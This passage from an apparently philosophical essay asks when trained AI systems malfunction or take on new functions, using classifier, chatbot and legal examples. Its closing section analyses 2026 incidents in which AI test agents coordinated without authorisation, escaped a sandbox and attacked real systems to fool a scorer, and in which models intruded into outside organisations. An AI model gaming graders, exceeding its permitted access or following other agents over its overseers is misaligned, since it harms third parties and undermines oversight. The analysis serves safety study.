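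For undamaged copies, though, Davies's conclusion is nearly right if we judge by training history. A classifier with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. If it used to succeed on a certain kind of patient and now regularly fails, either the images have changed or their relation to the disease has. Either way, a condition that explained its earlier success is missing. An undamaged copy can therefore fail only because conditions are unsuitable or because its function allows for some errors.

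Elselijn Kingma has raised a related problem for a statistical theory of health. What an organ should do depends on the situation. Digestion, for example, should slow down when a person sprints. But a paracetamol overdose is also a situation, and livers typically fail in it, so the theory would count a liver that fails after an overdose as functioning normally. Jansen's formula has the same problem. If the classifier's function is to find pneumonia in images from the first hospital's scanner, it isn't failing at that function when it clears sick patients at the second. If the situation could be defined as narrowly as we liked, no failure would have to count as a malfunction.

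A historical theory can limit this, because it counts a situation as normal only if the situation helps explain past success. Paracetamol overdoses don't help explain why livers spread, so they aren't normal conditions for a liver. A harmful situation can still be normal, though, since infections help explain why immune systems spread. Likewise, if the company trained its classifier on blurred images and it learned to cope with them, blur is among its normal conditions. The investigator can also test how narrowly to describe the situation. If images from other scanners work equally well at the same contrast, the make of scanner is irrelevant. But accuracy usually declines gradually as contrast falls, so the boundary of normal conditions will often be vague.

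John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths argued in 2017 that, in biology, an organism can go wrong in more ways than philosophers of medicine had recognised. Their point applies to trained systems too. An intact classifier that fails in unsuitable conditions has still gone wrong, so deciding that the failure is not a malfunction rules out only one kind of fault. A patient with undetected pneumonia is in the same danger whether the classifier's file was damaged or the image was too dark.

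Adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them, are a harder case. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. Suppose a simple pneumonia classifier adds up the brightness of a million pixels, each multiplied by a weight of +0.0002 or −0.0002. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total. The score rises by 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.0002 = 4. A score of −2 would become +2, which raises the probability of pneumonia from 12% to 88% under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.004.

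The two images look the same to a radiologist, but conditions may still have been abnormal for the classifier. Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that we should be slower to call responses to adversarial examples mistakes. Networks may be responding to patterns that help predict the right answers in their data, even though people can't see them. If so, an adversarial example resembles the corner mark. The pattern went with pneumonia in training, and the attacker has supplied it without the disease. Judged by its training history, the classifier is then missing a condition it needs to succeed.

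We may reach a different verdict if we go by the intended function. A spam filter's makers designed it to work against people trying to fool it, so an attack is one of its intended conditions. A hospital classifier may not have been designed for this, and a company that never promised resistance to tampering could reasonably call an altered X-ray unsuitable. It couldn't say the same of ordinary scanner noise that produced the same error.

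### Whether the test excuses too much

If an intact copy hardly ever malfunctions by the standard of its training, an investigator using that standard would blame unsuitable conditions for nearly every failure under distribution shift. This would include the corner-mark classifier's failure at the second hospital, because the classifier's success depended on a mark that the hospital's X-rays lack. The hospital would object that it bought a pneumonia detector and that its patients' lungs are not unusual.

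One reply is to train for robustness, so that the excuse of unsuitable conditions applies less often. If the company added training X-rays in which the mark did not reliably accompany the disease, relying on the mark would bring less reward, and the classifier would need another way to succeed, such as reading the lungs. The mark's presence would no longer help explain the classifier's success, so its absence would no longer be an unsuitable condition. In this sense, varied training widens a system's normal conditions. It may somewhat reduce accuracy at the first hospital, where the mark was a reliable clue.

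According to Sinha and colleagues, performance on unfamiliar data often improves most when developers train larger models on larger and more varied datasets and build in their knowledge of what should not affect the answer. Developers can also train for the worst case within a chosen range of shifts, but it is often unclear how wide that range should be, and some conditions will lie outside any range they choose.

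Robustness training also doesn't help us judge a system that never received it. Suppose one company trains its classifier on images from a single scanner, and another trains on images from twenty scanners, including several dark images. Both sell their classifiers for use in any hospital, and both classifiers fail on the same dark images. If we judge by training history, the first company can blame the darkness even though it took less care, while the second can't because its classifier was trained on dark images.

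Judging by intended function removes this advantage. Both companies offered a detector for any hospital, so the conditions they designed it for included ordinary variation between scanners. On Baker's definition, both products malfunctioned. Floridi and colleagues would say that both companies made a design error. Baker and Floridi's group disagree about the word, but on either description the fault lies with the product and not with the second hospital's scanner.

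As with blame, the investigator should go by what the company stated or knowingly accepted before the failure, not by what it later says it meant. She should also check that the promised function was possible, as Baker's definition requires. If a company promised that its classifier would find a disease in X-rays too dark for anyone or anything to see it, the promise was false, but the classifier did not malfunction by missing the disease.

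Some failures under distribution shift would still be due to unsuitable conditions by either standard. Suppose a new virus causes a form of pneumonia that looks unlike anything in the training images, and the company had limited its claims to the forms known at the time. The classifier misses the first patients with the new form, although it was copied faithfully and works as well as ever on the older ones. It doesn't need repair, but the hospital should stop relying on it for patients who may have the virus until someone has tested it on such patients.

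## Deciding when a new use is legitimate

Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on patients with the new virus, and the classifier does well. The doctors now want to rely on it for these patients too. This use would be new, because neither the training nor the company's claims covered the disease. Whether the hospital may go ahead is a separate question from whether finding the new disease would become part of what the classifier is for, so that missing a case would be a failure of function. People often confuse the two questions, but their answers can differ, because a thing can do a job well without that job becoming its function.

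### How old features get new jobs

Biologists face the same question about organs. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, noted that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that natural selection built for their present role and for any feature that is useful now, whatever its origin. They kept the word for the first sense and coined "exaptation" for a feature that is useful now but that selection didn't build for that use. Darwin had already described an example. A young mammal's skull bones have not yet fused, which helps it through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles also have unfused skull bones, and they only have to get out of an egg. Darwin inferred that the unfused joints came from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later benefited from them at birth.

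In Gould and Vrba's terminology, adaptations have functions, while exaptations have only effects. Feathers show how an effect can lead to a function. Gould and Vrba use a common hypothesis, without vouching for it, that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm. Under this hypothesis, larger feathers on the arms then helped the animals catch insects, and later made flight possible. At each step, selection then modified the animal for the new use.

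A single behaviour can also combine an old structure with a new habit. The black heron of Africa spreads its wings to shade shallow water while fishing. Its wings don't seem to differ from those of related birds that don't fish this way, so the wing is an exaptation when used as a sunshade. The habit of spreading the wings appears to be inherited, and Gould and Vrba class it as an adaptation for fishing.

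If only the original selection counted, feathers would still be for warmth. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition therefore follows Millikan's but counts only recent selection, so feathers can be for flight whatever they did first (quoted in full in Schwartz 1999, *Proper Function and Recent Selection*). Another advantage is that biologists tend to know more about recent selection than about selection in the distant past.

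Schwartz doubts that they know enough. A useful trait may have stopped varying, which leaves no differences for selection to act on, or selection may be keeping it for some other effect. For example, researchers removed a gene called Syk from mice to study how it affects the development of immune cells. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also helps to form blood vessels. Selection may be preserving the gene for that effect, however useful it is to the immune system. Schwartz proposes that a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past and that effect has recently contributed to survival and reproduction.

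An investigator of a trained system has an advantage over a biologist, because companies keep records of what they chose and why. Suppose the hospital uses the classifier to find the new virus for a year, while the company keeps selling it only because it finds ordinary pneumonia. Under Godfrey-Smith's rule, finding the virus isn't yet a function of the classifier. The same is true under Schwartz's rule, because nobody has ever selected the classifier for finding the virus. If other hospitals then order copies because it finds the virus, doing so can count as a function under both rules.

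### Plates, aspirin and plans

Tools take on new uses far more often than organs do. Beth Preston, a philosopher of technology, describes her theory of such changes in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on artefacts, where she distinguishes a tool's proper function from its system functions. The proper function of plates is to hold food, because people have kept making plates for that purpose. But a plate can also catch water under a potted plant, and a stack of plates can press moisture out of tofu. These are system functions, Preston's name for the causal-role functions that Cummins described.

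The difference affects what counts as a malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the word "malfunction" seems right only when a thing fails at its proper function. A plate that breaks under a normal dinner is defective, but if someone puts a plate under a plant pot and it is too small, they simply chose the wrong plate.

A new use can become a proper function when people start making more of the thing because of it. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that tools in general acquire their functions this way rather than from the maker's intention. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and the ice lolly from a fruit drink that someone left outdoors on a freezing night with a stick in it. In both cases, somebody noticed a desirable result and reproduced it. On this view, a use that one person tries once, or that soon dies out, doesn't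 change what the thing is for.

None of this shows whether a use is a good idea. For that, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas offer a better starting point. In Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, the basic notion is the use plan, a series of considered actions with an object that leads to some goal. Making coffee involves pouring water into the pot, filling the filter and so on. Someone can justifiably call a capacity of an object its function, relative to a plan, if three conditions hold:

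1. She believes that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it.
2. She can justify those beliefs.
3. She has told others about the plan and why she thinks it works, or has learned this from its designer.

One object can have different functions under different plans. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose for a headache, and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day to prevent clots.

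Houkes and Vermaas also distinguish rational use from proper use. A use is rational if it follows a plan that makes practical sense, and proper if it follows a plan that society has institutionalised, typically because recognised designers produced it. Opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver is rational but not proper. A proper use can also be irrational, because designers make mistakes. Proper use can vary from place to place. For example, some stretches of the Rhine are reserved for factory cooling and others for swimming. Similarly, a language model's proper use varies if one company licenses it for drafting contracts and another for tutoring children.

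Ordinary users can design plans too. *Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2010) counts parents who use a telephone to listen to their sleeping children as designers. But it also requires some support beyond the user's wishes for ascribing any function, even a temporary one.

### A test for new uses

We can build a test from these ideas. A new use is legitimate if there is a justified plan for it, there is evidence that the system can do the job, and the people responsible accept the use.

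The plan has to cover what happens when the system is wrong. Suppose a doctor will read every X-ray anyway, and the hospital will use the classifier only to decide which patients with the virus she sees first. A miss would then delay a patient's care. If the hospital plans to send patients home based on the classifier's output alone, a patient could die because of a miss, and test results that were good enough to justify the first plan may not be good enough for this one.

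Evidence from the old use may not apply to the new one. Safety engineers prepare what Hodge and colleagues call a safety case, a structured argument with documents that describe the use, the system and its surroundings. They also have independent testers check the model. The safety case's guarantees hold only within the conditions it covers, so for the new virus the hospital needs a new argument and probably more patients than it expects. Suppose the classifier catches all of the first 50 cases. A classifier that misses one case in twenty would still catch all 50 about 8% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. To be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than one in a hundred, the hospital would need about 300 cases without a miss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

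Acceptance matters because somebody has to answer for any harm. This condition is easy to meet when the stakes are low. For example, nobody needs a potter's permission to stand a plant on a plate. At the hospital, the doctors and managers have to accept the plan, and patients should know about it if it changes their care. The company's agreement matters too, particularly if only the company can monitor or correct the classifier. But its refusal shouldn't always be decisive, because it might forbid a use only to protect another of its products. The company could then complain of a breach of contract, but its refusal wouldn't show that the use was dangerous or badly planned.

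Whether a use passes the test doesn't depend on what the system is for. A research team can properly try the classifier on tuberculosis, even though detecting it isn't the classifier's function. A company could train a chatbot to keep lonely people talking by rewarding it for long conversations. On a selected-effects theory, prolonging conversations would then be the chatbot's function. Using it to do so would still fail the test if the company had no good reason to think longer conversations helped its users.

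### An assistant that people use for emotional support

In a constructed example, a company provides a general assistant for writing, programming and answering questions. A man tells it that his marriage is ending and that he can't sleep. It replies with a checklist for dividing household property. The checklist is accurate but poor support. Whether the assistant has failed at its function depends on when this happens and on which account of function we use.

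At the first stage, people have begun using the assistant for support without the company's knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander held that users can give a tool a function immediately, so a woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe makes hammering the heel's function. By that standard, the assistant has already failed the man. Houkes and Vermaas would require him to have a reason to think that the assistant can comfort him, and to have learned the plan from someone or passed it on. If he has just tried it on impulse, he has no justified claim that support is its function.

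On the selected-effects account, support at this stage is usually just a useful effect, like the shade from the heron's wing before selection favoured fishing that way. But general assistants learn from people's preferences between answers, and if some of those answers were replies to someone in distress, training has already selected for a little of the behaviour, even though the company never advertised it. An investigator would have to check the training data before concluding that support was entirely new.

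At the second stage, the company learns what people are doing and decides to design for it. It adds a button labelled "Talk something through", writes instructions telling the assistant to listen before offering advice, and arranges for people in danger to reach a human service. It does not change the weights. Support is now an intended function, so the checklist is a failure by the company's own standard. If the company can justify the plan, support is also a proper use in Houkes and Vermaas's sense.

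On the historical account, the answer at this stage is more mixed. The new button and instructions have a derived proper function from the start, because the company made them to provide support. The weights don't get one this way, because the company produced them earlier for other reasons. But suppose the company was about to retire the model but kept it running because people found it comforting. The copies now in service would then be there partly because earlier copies gave support. On Eaton's view, this is how a tool's function changes, and it requires no retraining. It wouldn't be enough for the company just to announce that it welcomes the use.

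At the third stage, the company trains the assistant on feedback from these conversations. Support can now be a function of the trained behaviour on the selected-effects account, but which kind of support depends on the feedback. Suppose the company compares two kinds of reply to people whose relationships are ending:

| Reply | Users who approve at once | Users who feel better two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
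| Takes the user's side | 80% | 40% |
| Listens, then suggests calling a friend | 60% | 55% |

If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either reply and the reward is immediate approval, the softmax formula gives an average push of 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.05 towards taking the user's side. If the reward is how people feel two weeks later, the push is 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.475), or about −0.04, away from taking his side. A reply that soothes the man tonight but leaves him worse off two weeks later therefore performs the function that the first kind of training gives it. It fails by the standard of the second kind, and also if the company intended lasting help.

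The checklist is a failure under either kind of feedback if people disliked such replies. The accounts disagree most about the earlier stages:

| Account | People use it on their own | Company supports the use | Company trains on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's intention | Failure of function | Failure of function | Failure of function |
| Use plans | Only if the user has a justified, shared plan | If the company's plan is justified | If the company's plan is justified |
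| Company's intention | No failure of function | Failure of function | Failure of function |
| Selected effects | Usually no failure of function | Only if support helps explain why the copies are in service | Failure at whatever the feedback rewarded |
| System functions alone | No malfunction | No malfunction | No malfunction |

Even after the third stage, many of the abilities the assistant uses to give support are older than the support function. Its grammar and its ability to keep track of a conversation came from earlier training, and are exaptations for comforting people, like the heron's wing. If the assistant forgets that the man has a sister, an old ability has failed in a new use. If it remembers her and still sends the checklist, the cause is more likely the newer habit.

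Suppose the company later stops this training but continues the service. Under Godfrey-Smith's rule, the assistant could then lose its support function, just as a model later trained only on programming could lose the function of being polite. Under Schwartz's rule, the assistant would keep the function as long as providing support still helped to keep it in service. Schwartz's objection to Godfrey-Smith applies here too. The company might be keeping the model only because programmers pay for it, so its survival alone wouldn't show that anyone had selected it for support.

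The legitimacy of the use changes differently over the three stages. In the first, it is sensible for a man to use the assistant to put his feelings into words before phoning his sister. He can judge for himself whether it is working, and he bears most of the risk. Someone who relies on the assistant instead of emergency help has no evidence that it can do that job. Legitimacy can therefore differ between two people using the same assistant on the same night.

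The company's support at the second stage shows that it accepts the new use, but isn't evidence that the assistant handles it well. Suppose the company tests 1,000 conversations, and reviewers approve of the assistant's replies in 960. Only 20 of the conversations involve someone in danger, and the assistant handles 12 of those well. The 96% average could justify offering support for everyday troubles if people in danger reliably reach a human, but not leaving those people to the assistant, which succeeds with only 60% of them. Training at the third stage doesn't by itself make the use more legitimate, and because it changes the system, the company has to test the system again.

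### Tasks that a prompt sets

The man could also have begun by writing, "Please just listen, and don't give me advice." The checklist would then go against an explicit instruction, and one might say that the assistant had failed at a function it acquired a moment earlier. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that prompts, the instructions or examples in a model's input, let it perform many tasks that nobody explicitly designed it for. In the first version of their paper, they also list learning from the prompt as one of the features that help connect a model's states with the world.

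The best argument for functions of this kind relies on derived proper functions. Developers train assistants to carry out whatever task is in the prompt, much as the chameleon's pigment mechanism is for matching whatever background the animal is on. If the man asks the assistant to listen, its reply is for listening, even if no earlier prompt contained quite the same request. The function lasts until the conversation ends or he asks for something else. This explains well why we ordinarily judge that an assistant has failed at something when it gives a flawless Spanish translation to a user who asked for French, even if it is generally good at translating.

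The weakness is that the prompt doesn't select anything. It changes the input but not the weights, so the assistant arguably has only its old function of following instructions, which it is now failing to perform. Roloff's defence of derived functions partly answers this, because on his account a derived function is the producer's function as it applies to the present situation. But then a prompt only determines what the existing function requires in that situation, whereas training can add a new one.

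Such functions are also very easy to acquire. If a user asks for next week's winning lottery numbers, the reply would seem to acquire the function of stating them, although nothing could perform that function. We could limit the argument to the kinds of tasks that training rewarded, or follow Houkes and Vermaas and require some support for believing that the system has the capacity. Either restriction excludes the lottery request, but both leave some cases unclear. The argument also works badly for a model that has only been pre-trained, because nobody trained it to obey requests. It may continue the man's message with more complaints instead of answering him.

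Prompts can also conflict. The company's hidden instructions might tell the assistant not to act as a counsellor while the man asks it to be one. If training rewarded the assistant for putting the company's instructions first, a polite refusal performs its function even though it disappoints him. If there is no such conflict and the man asked for something other than the checklist, the argument gives a selected-effects theorist a reason to count the checklist as a failure even at the first stage. But the argument doesn't make the use legitimate, because a user's request is no evidence that the assistant can do the task safely.

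### Purpose and modification in European law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act relies mainly on what the provider has stated. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Intentions the provider hasn't stated don't count, and neither does the effect that training selected for.

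Article 3 also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse along with those of the intended purpose. "Misuse" implies less blame here than in ordinary speech, because it would cover a sensible new use that passed every part of the test above if the provider's documents didn't include it.

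A "substantial modification" is a change to a system, after it has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. This assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. A system can keep learning without being substantially modified if the provider set out the changes in advance and documented them in that assessment.

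Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose an employer uses the general assistant to rank job applicants, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed any of the assistant's weights. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to cooperate with the employer unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

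Emotional support is not on that list, so a business that repurposed the assistant to comfort people would not normally trigger Article 25. It might do so if it offered the assistant as a medical device for treating depression, or had it infer people's emotions from their voices. The assistant isn't classed as high-risk just because a bad reply could harm the man.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act.

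The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build from them. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is indicative, and the company's duties cover only the modification. If the company can't find out how much computing power the original took, it uses a third of a fixed figure instead.

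An example shows how high this threshold is. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed for training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose another company licenses this model and trains it on 50 million tokens of support conversations. By the same estimate, it uses 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Even if reinforcement learning took a hundred times as much, the total would be far below the line. Yet this training could give the model a function it didn't have before.

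### Intended use and planned changes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its intended use is, for example, to diagnose or treat a disease. The FDA's regulation 21 CFR 801.4 defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Officials can infer that intent from advertisements and other statements, from the product's design, or from the circumstances in which a company distributes it. These circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose for which it is neither labelled nor advertised.

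Since 2021, however, the regulation has not treated a company with an authorised device as intending an unapproved use solely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way. US law also generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for an unapproved purpose when treating their own patients. An American radiologist could therefore try an authorised pneumonia classifier on patients with the new virus without the company having intended that use. The doctor, who can examine the patient and overrule the classifier, is partly responsible for accepting the use.

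The label can also determine whether the FDA's device rules apply. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with diagnosing or treating disease. The assistant may be outside those rules if the company says it is for talking through a bad day, but if the company says it treats depression, it is probably a medical device, even if the weights are identical.

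In 2022, Congress created a procedure for AI devices that will change after approval, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks companies to describe the changes they expect to make, how they will develop and test them, and the benefits and risks they foresee. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. The changes should keep the device within its intended use. A company could plan to retrain its classifier for scanners that produce darker images, but adding a different disease would probably require a new application.

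### Where law and philosophy part

A US change control plan resembles a use plan because it sets out in advance what people will do and why they expect it to work. The law also requires evidence for some uses, as the test of legitimacy does. But legal purpose and philosophical function can change at different times. When the company puts "Talk something through" on its website at the second stage, it may immediately change the assistant's intended purpose in EU law without changing the model. If it instead said nothing and trained the model on support conversations, the model could acquire a selected function while the documents still described a tool for writing and programming. A regulator could treat the training as evidence of what the company intended, particularly under the FDA's broader definition, but that evidence wouldn't be conclusive.

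The difference is justified because a company needs to know its duties before it sells a product, and a patient or an official should be able to find out who holds them. Anyone can read a label, but few outsiders can inspect a training run. For the same reason, the law has to settle which standard applies when several conflict. Philosophers can stop at saying that the checklist fails the man's purpose and not the one that training selected, but a court has to decide whether the company owes him anything.

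The compute threshold is harder to defend as a way of identifying new uses, because the amount of training is a poor guide to what the model is being trained to do. In the multiple-choice experiment, a modest amount of training switched a small model from solving problems to picking option A. The threshold makes more sense as a way of deciding who should document a model's training, since a company that has done a thousandth of the training can't say much about the rest. Article 25 of the Act covers changed purposes, but only when the new purpose is high-risk. A company could use a few million tokens of training to turn the assistant into a late-night companion whose function was to keep the man talking, and still stay below the threshold and outside Article 25.

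## Applying the judgement to two incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests of how well the models could hack. Each company had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability, and the affected organisations had no part in the test. The main difference is that OpenAI's models knowingly went outside their instructions, whereas Anthropic's acted on a false statement in theirs.

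People often call such events malfunctions. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the Anthropic case to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". That wording leaves open whether the model or the test environment was at fault, and so which needs repair. The source is a machine-generated entry in an incident monitor and does not represent the OECD's official views.

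### How OpenAI's agents tried to cheat a test

The OpenAI incident began with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. Each task names a software flaw, and the model proves it has exploited the flaw by retrieving hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI gave these tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a language model that can run commands and use other software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. The agents were instructed to use only the named flaw and were told that any other approach would fail.

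*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

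The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that this was not the main aim. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. However, they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag.

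The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer in their written reasoning, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) nevertheless calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident, though the agents were trying to cheat on either account.

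The agents could have stopped much earlier and passed by submitting the flags they already had, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its flag.

### What OpenAI's training had plausibly rewarded

The first step in the ordered test is to check whether the running copies were faithful. Nothing suggests they were damaged. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to missing safeguards and to patterns it also found in training. Agents running two different models took part.

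To judge the conditions, we need to know what training had selected. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI says this behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". In one case, an agent told to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. If such rewards were common, getting results by going outside the task was one of the effects training selected.

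The July conditions were not entirely new to the model either. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, some training tasks in May were accidentally impossible because the agents could not reach the files they needed. OpenAI also trained the research model during a period when agents had an earlier message board and unintended access to the internet. If going outside the task earned rewards in those conditions, they were normal conditions for that behaviour, even though OpenAI wanted to avoid them.

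Training could favour cheating that rarely works if honest work and stopping earn no reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on tasks with no honest solution a model keeps trying honestly in 90% of attempts, stops and reports the problem in 5%, and goes outside the task in 5%. Going outside earns a reward of 1 one time in twenty, and all other outcomes earn 0. The mean reward is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. By the softmax formula, the push towards going outside is 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.0025), or about 0.0024, and training pushes against both alternatives.

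If training did reward this behaviour, the agents were doing what it had favoured. Yet the attack failed even as a way of earning reward. It did not improve the agents' scores, because they were wrong about the scorer. Judged by training history alone, their disposition to cheat was intact and failed because it met unsuitable conditions. Nobody would want to correct that failure by giving the agents better information about the scorer.

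A wish for reward also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for others. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Following a partner's instructions is usually sensible in authorised teamwork, but the instructions on the message board came from agents with different tasks and no authority. One agent had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

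If training rewarded only authorised teamwork, this was a useful habit in unsuitable conditions. But OpenAI found that unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the model. Training may have come to reward unauthorised communication too, in which case the message board was also a normal condition.

### Whether OpenAI's model was defective

The verdict is much clearer by the standard of intention. The instructions ruled out the agents' methods, and the agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

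OpenAI could say in the model's defence that the conditions were unsuitable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit through the named flaw. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. So the impossible tasks almost certainly contributed to the attack.

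However, an impossible task doesn't make an instruction unclear, and the agents could have stopped. OpenAI had chosen to run the model on very hard tasks without its usual safeguards, so the test should have allowed for agents getting stuck. The model itself was therefore at fault, though Baker would call this a malfunction and Floridi's group would call it a design error. The failure was also common, since more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined the attack.

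The sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran, was also defective. It was meant to contain agents that were trying to hack, but flaws in it let them out.

Judging by use means asking whether OpenAI's testers were using the model legitimately. Measuring a model's hacking ability before release is a good purpose, but the plan depended on the sandbox, and there was already evidence that it leaked. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI later found and repaired a serious breach, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

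OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. That reduces their personal blame, but the company as a whole had the information. Hugging Face had also never accepted the risk. So although the test had a legitimate purpose, by July OpenAI could no longer justify running it that way.

### Remedies for the OpenAI case

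If the agents were doing what training favoured, the rewards have to change. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders (programs or models that score an agent's work) to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the example above, suppose that the reward for stopping is now 0.5. The mean reward rises to 0.0275, and the push towards stopping is about 0.024. Training still pushes the model towards going outside the task, by about 0.001, because the reward for doing so is slightly above the mean. It starts to push against going outside only when the model stops in about a tenth of its attempts, which raises the mean above that reward. The first updates could therefore make both behaviours more common.

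Judging by intention supports the same retraining, but it also means the tests should be improved, either by removing the impossible tasks or by stating clearly that stopping is acceptable. OpenAI is addressing the misplaced trust between agents by building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

Under the verdict by use, restrictions are needed whatever caused the behaviour. OpenAI has increased isolation and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluation. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That doesn't mean the model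 itself is sound. If 1,000 of 50,000 agents would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10 attacking.

### Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six test runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found these runs by reviewing 141,006 runs. The models' task was to retrieve a flag in a fictional scenario built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

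In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

In a properly sealed exercise, everything a model can reach belongs to the exercise. A policy of attacking whatever might lead to the flag would therefore earn the same reward as a policy of attacking only what is in scope, just as moving right and getting the coin earned the same reward in CoinRun. If Anthropic trained its models on sealed exercises of this kind, everything within reach had always been in scope until the internet connection put other systems within reach. Attacking anything within reach had been acceptable partly because the exercise was sealed, so the absence of the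 seal was an unsuitable condition by the standard of training history.

It was also unsuitable by the standard of intention, at least when each run began. Anthropic had planned a sealed test and told the models that they were in one. A human tester whose employer gave the same false assurance would have a good excuse for the first intrusion. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. That is right about the evaluation system as a whole, which malfunctioned because it was supposed to be sealed and wasn't.

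### What the models' own evidence changes

The excuse becomes weaker once a model has evidence that its target is real. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved different models, which responded differently:

| Model | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|
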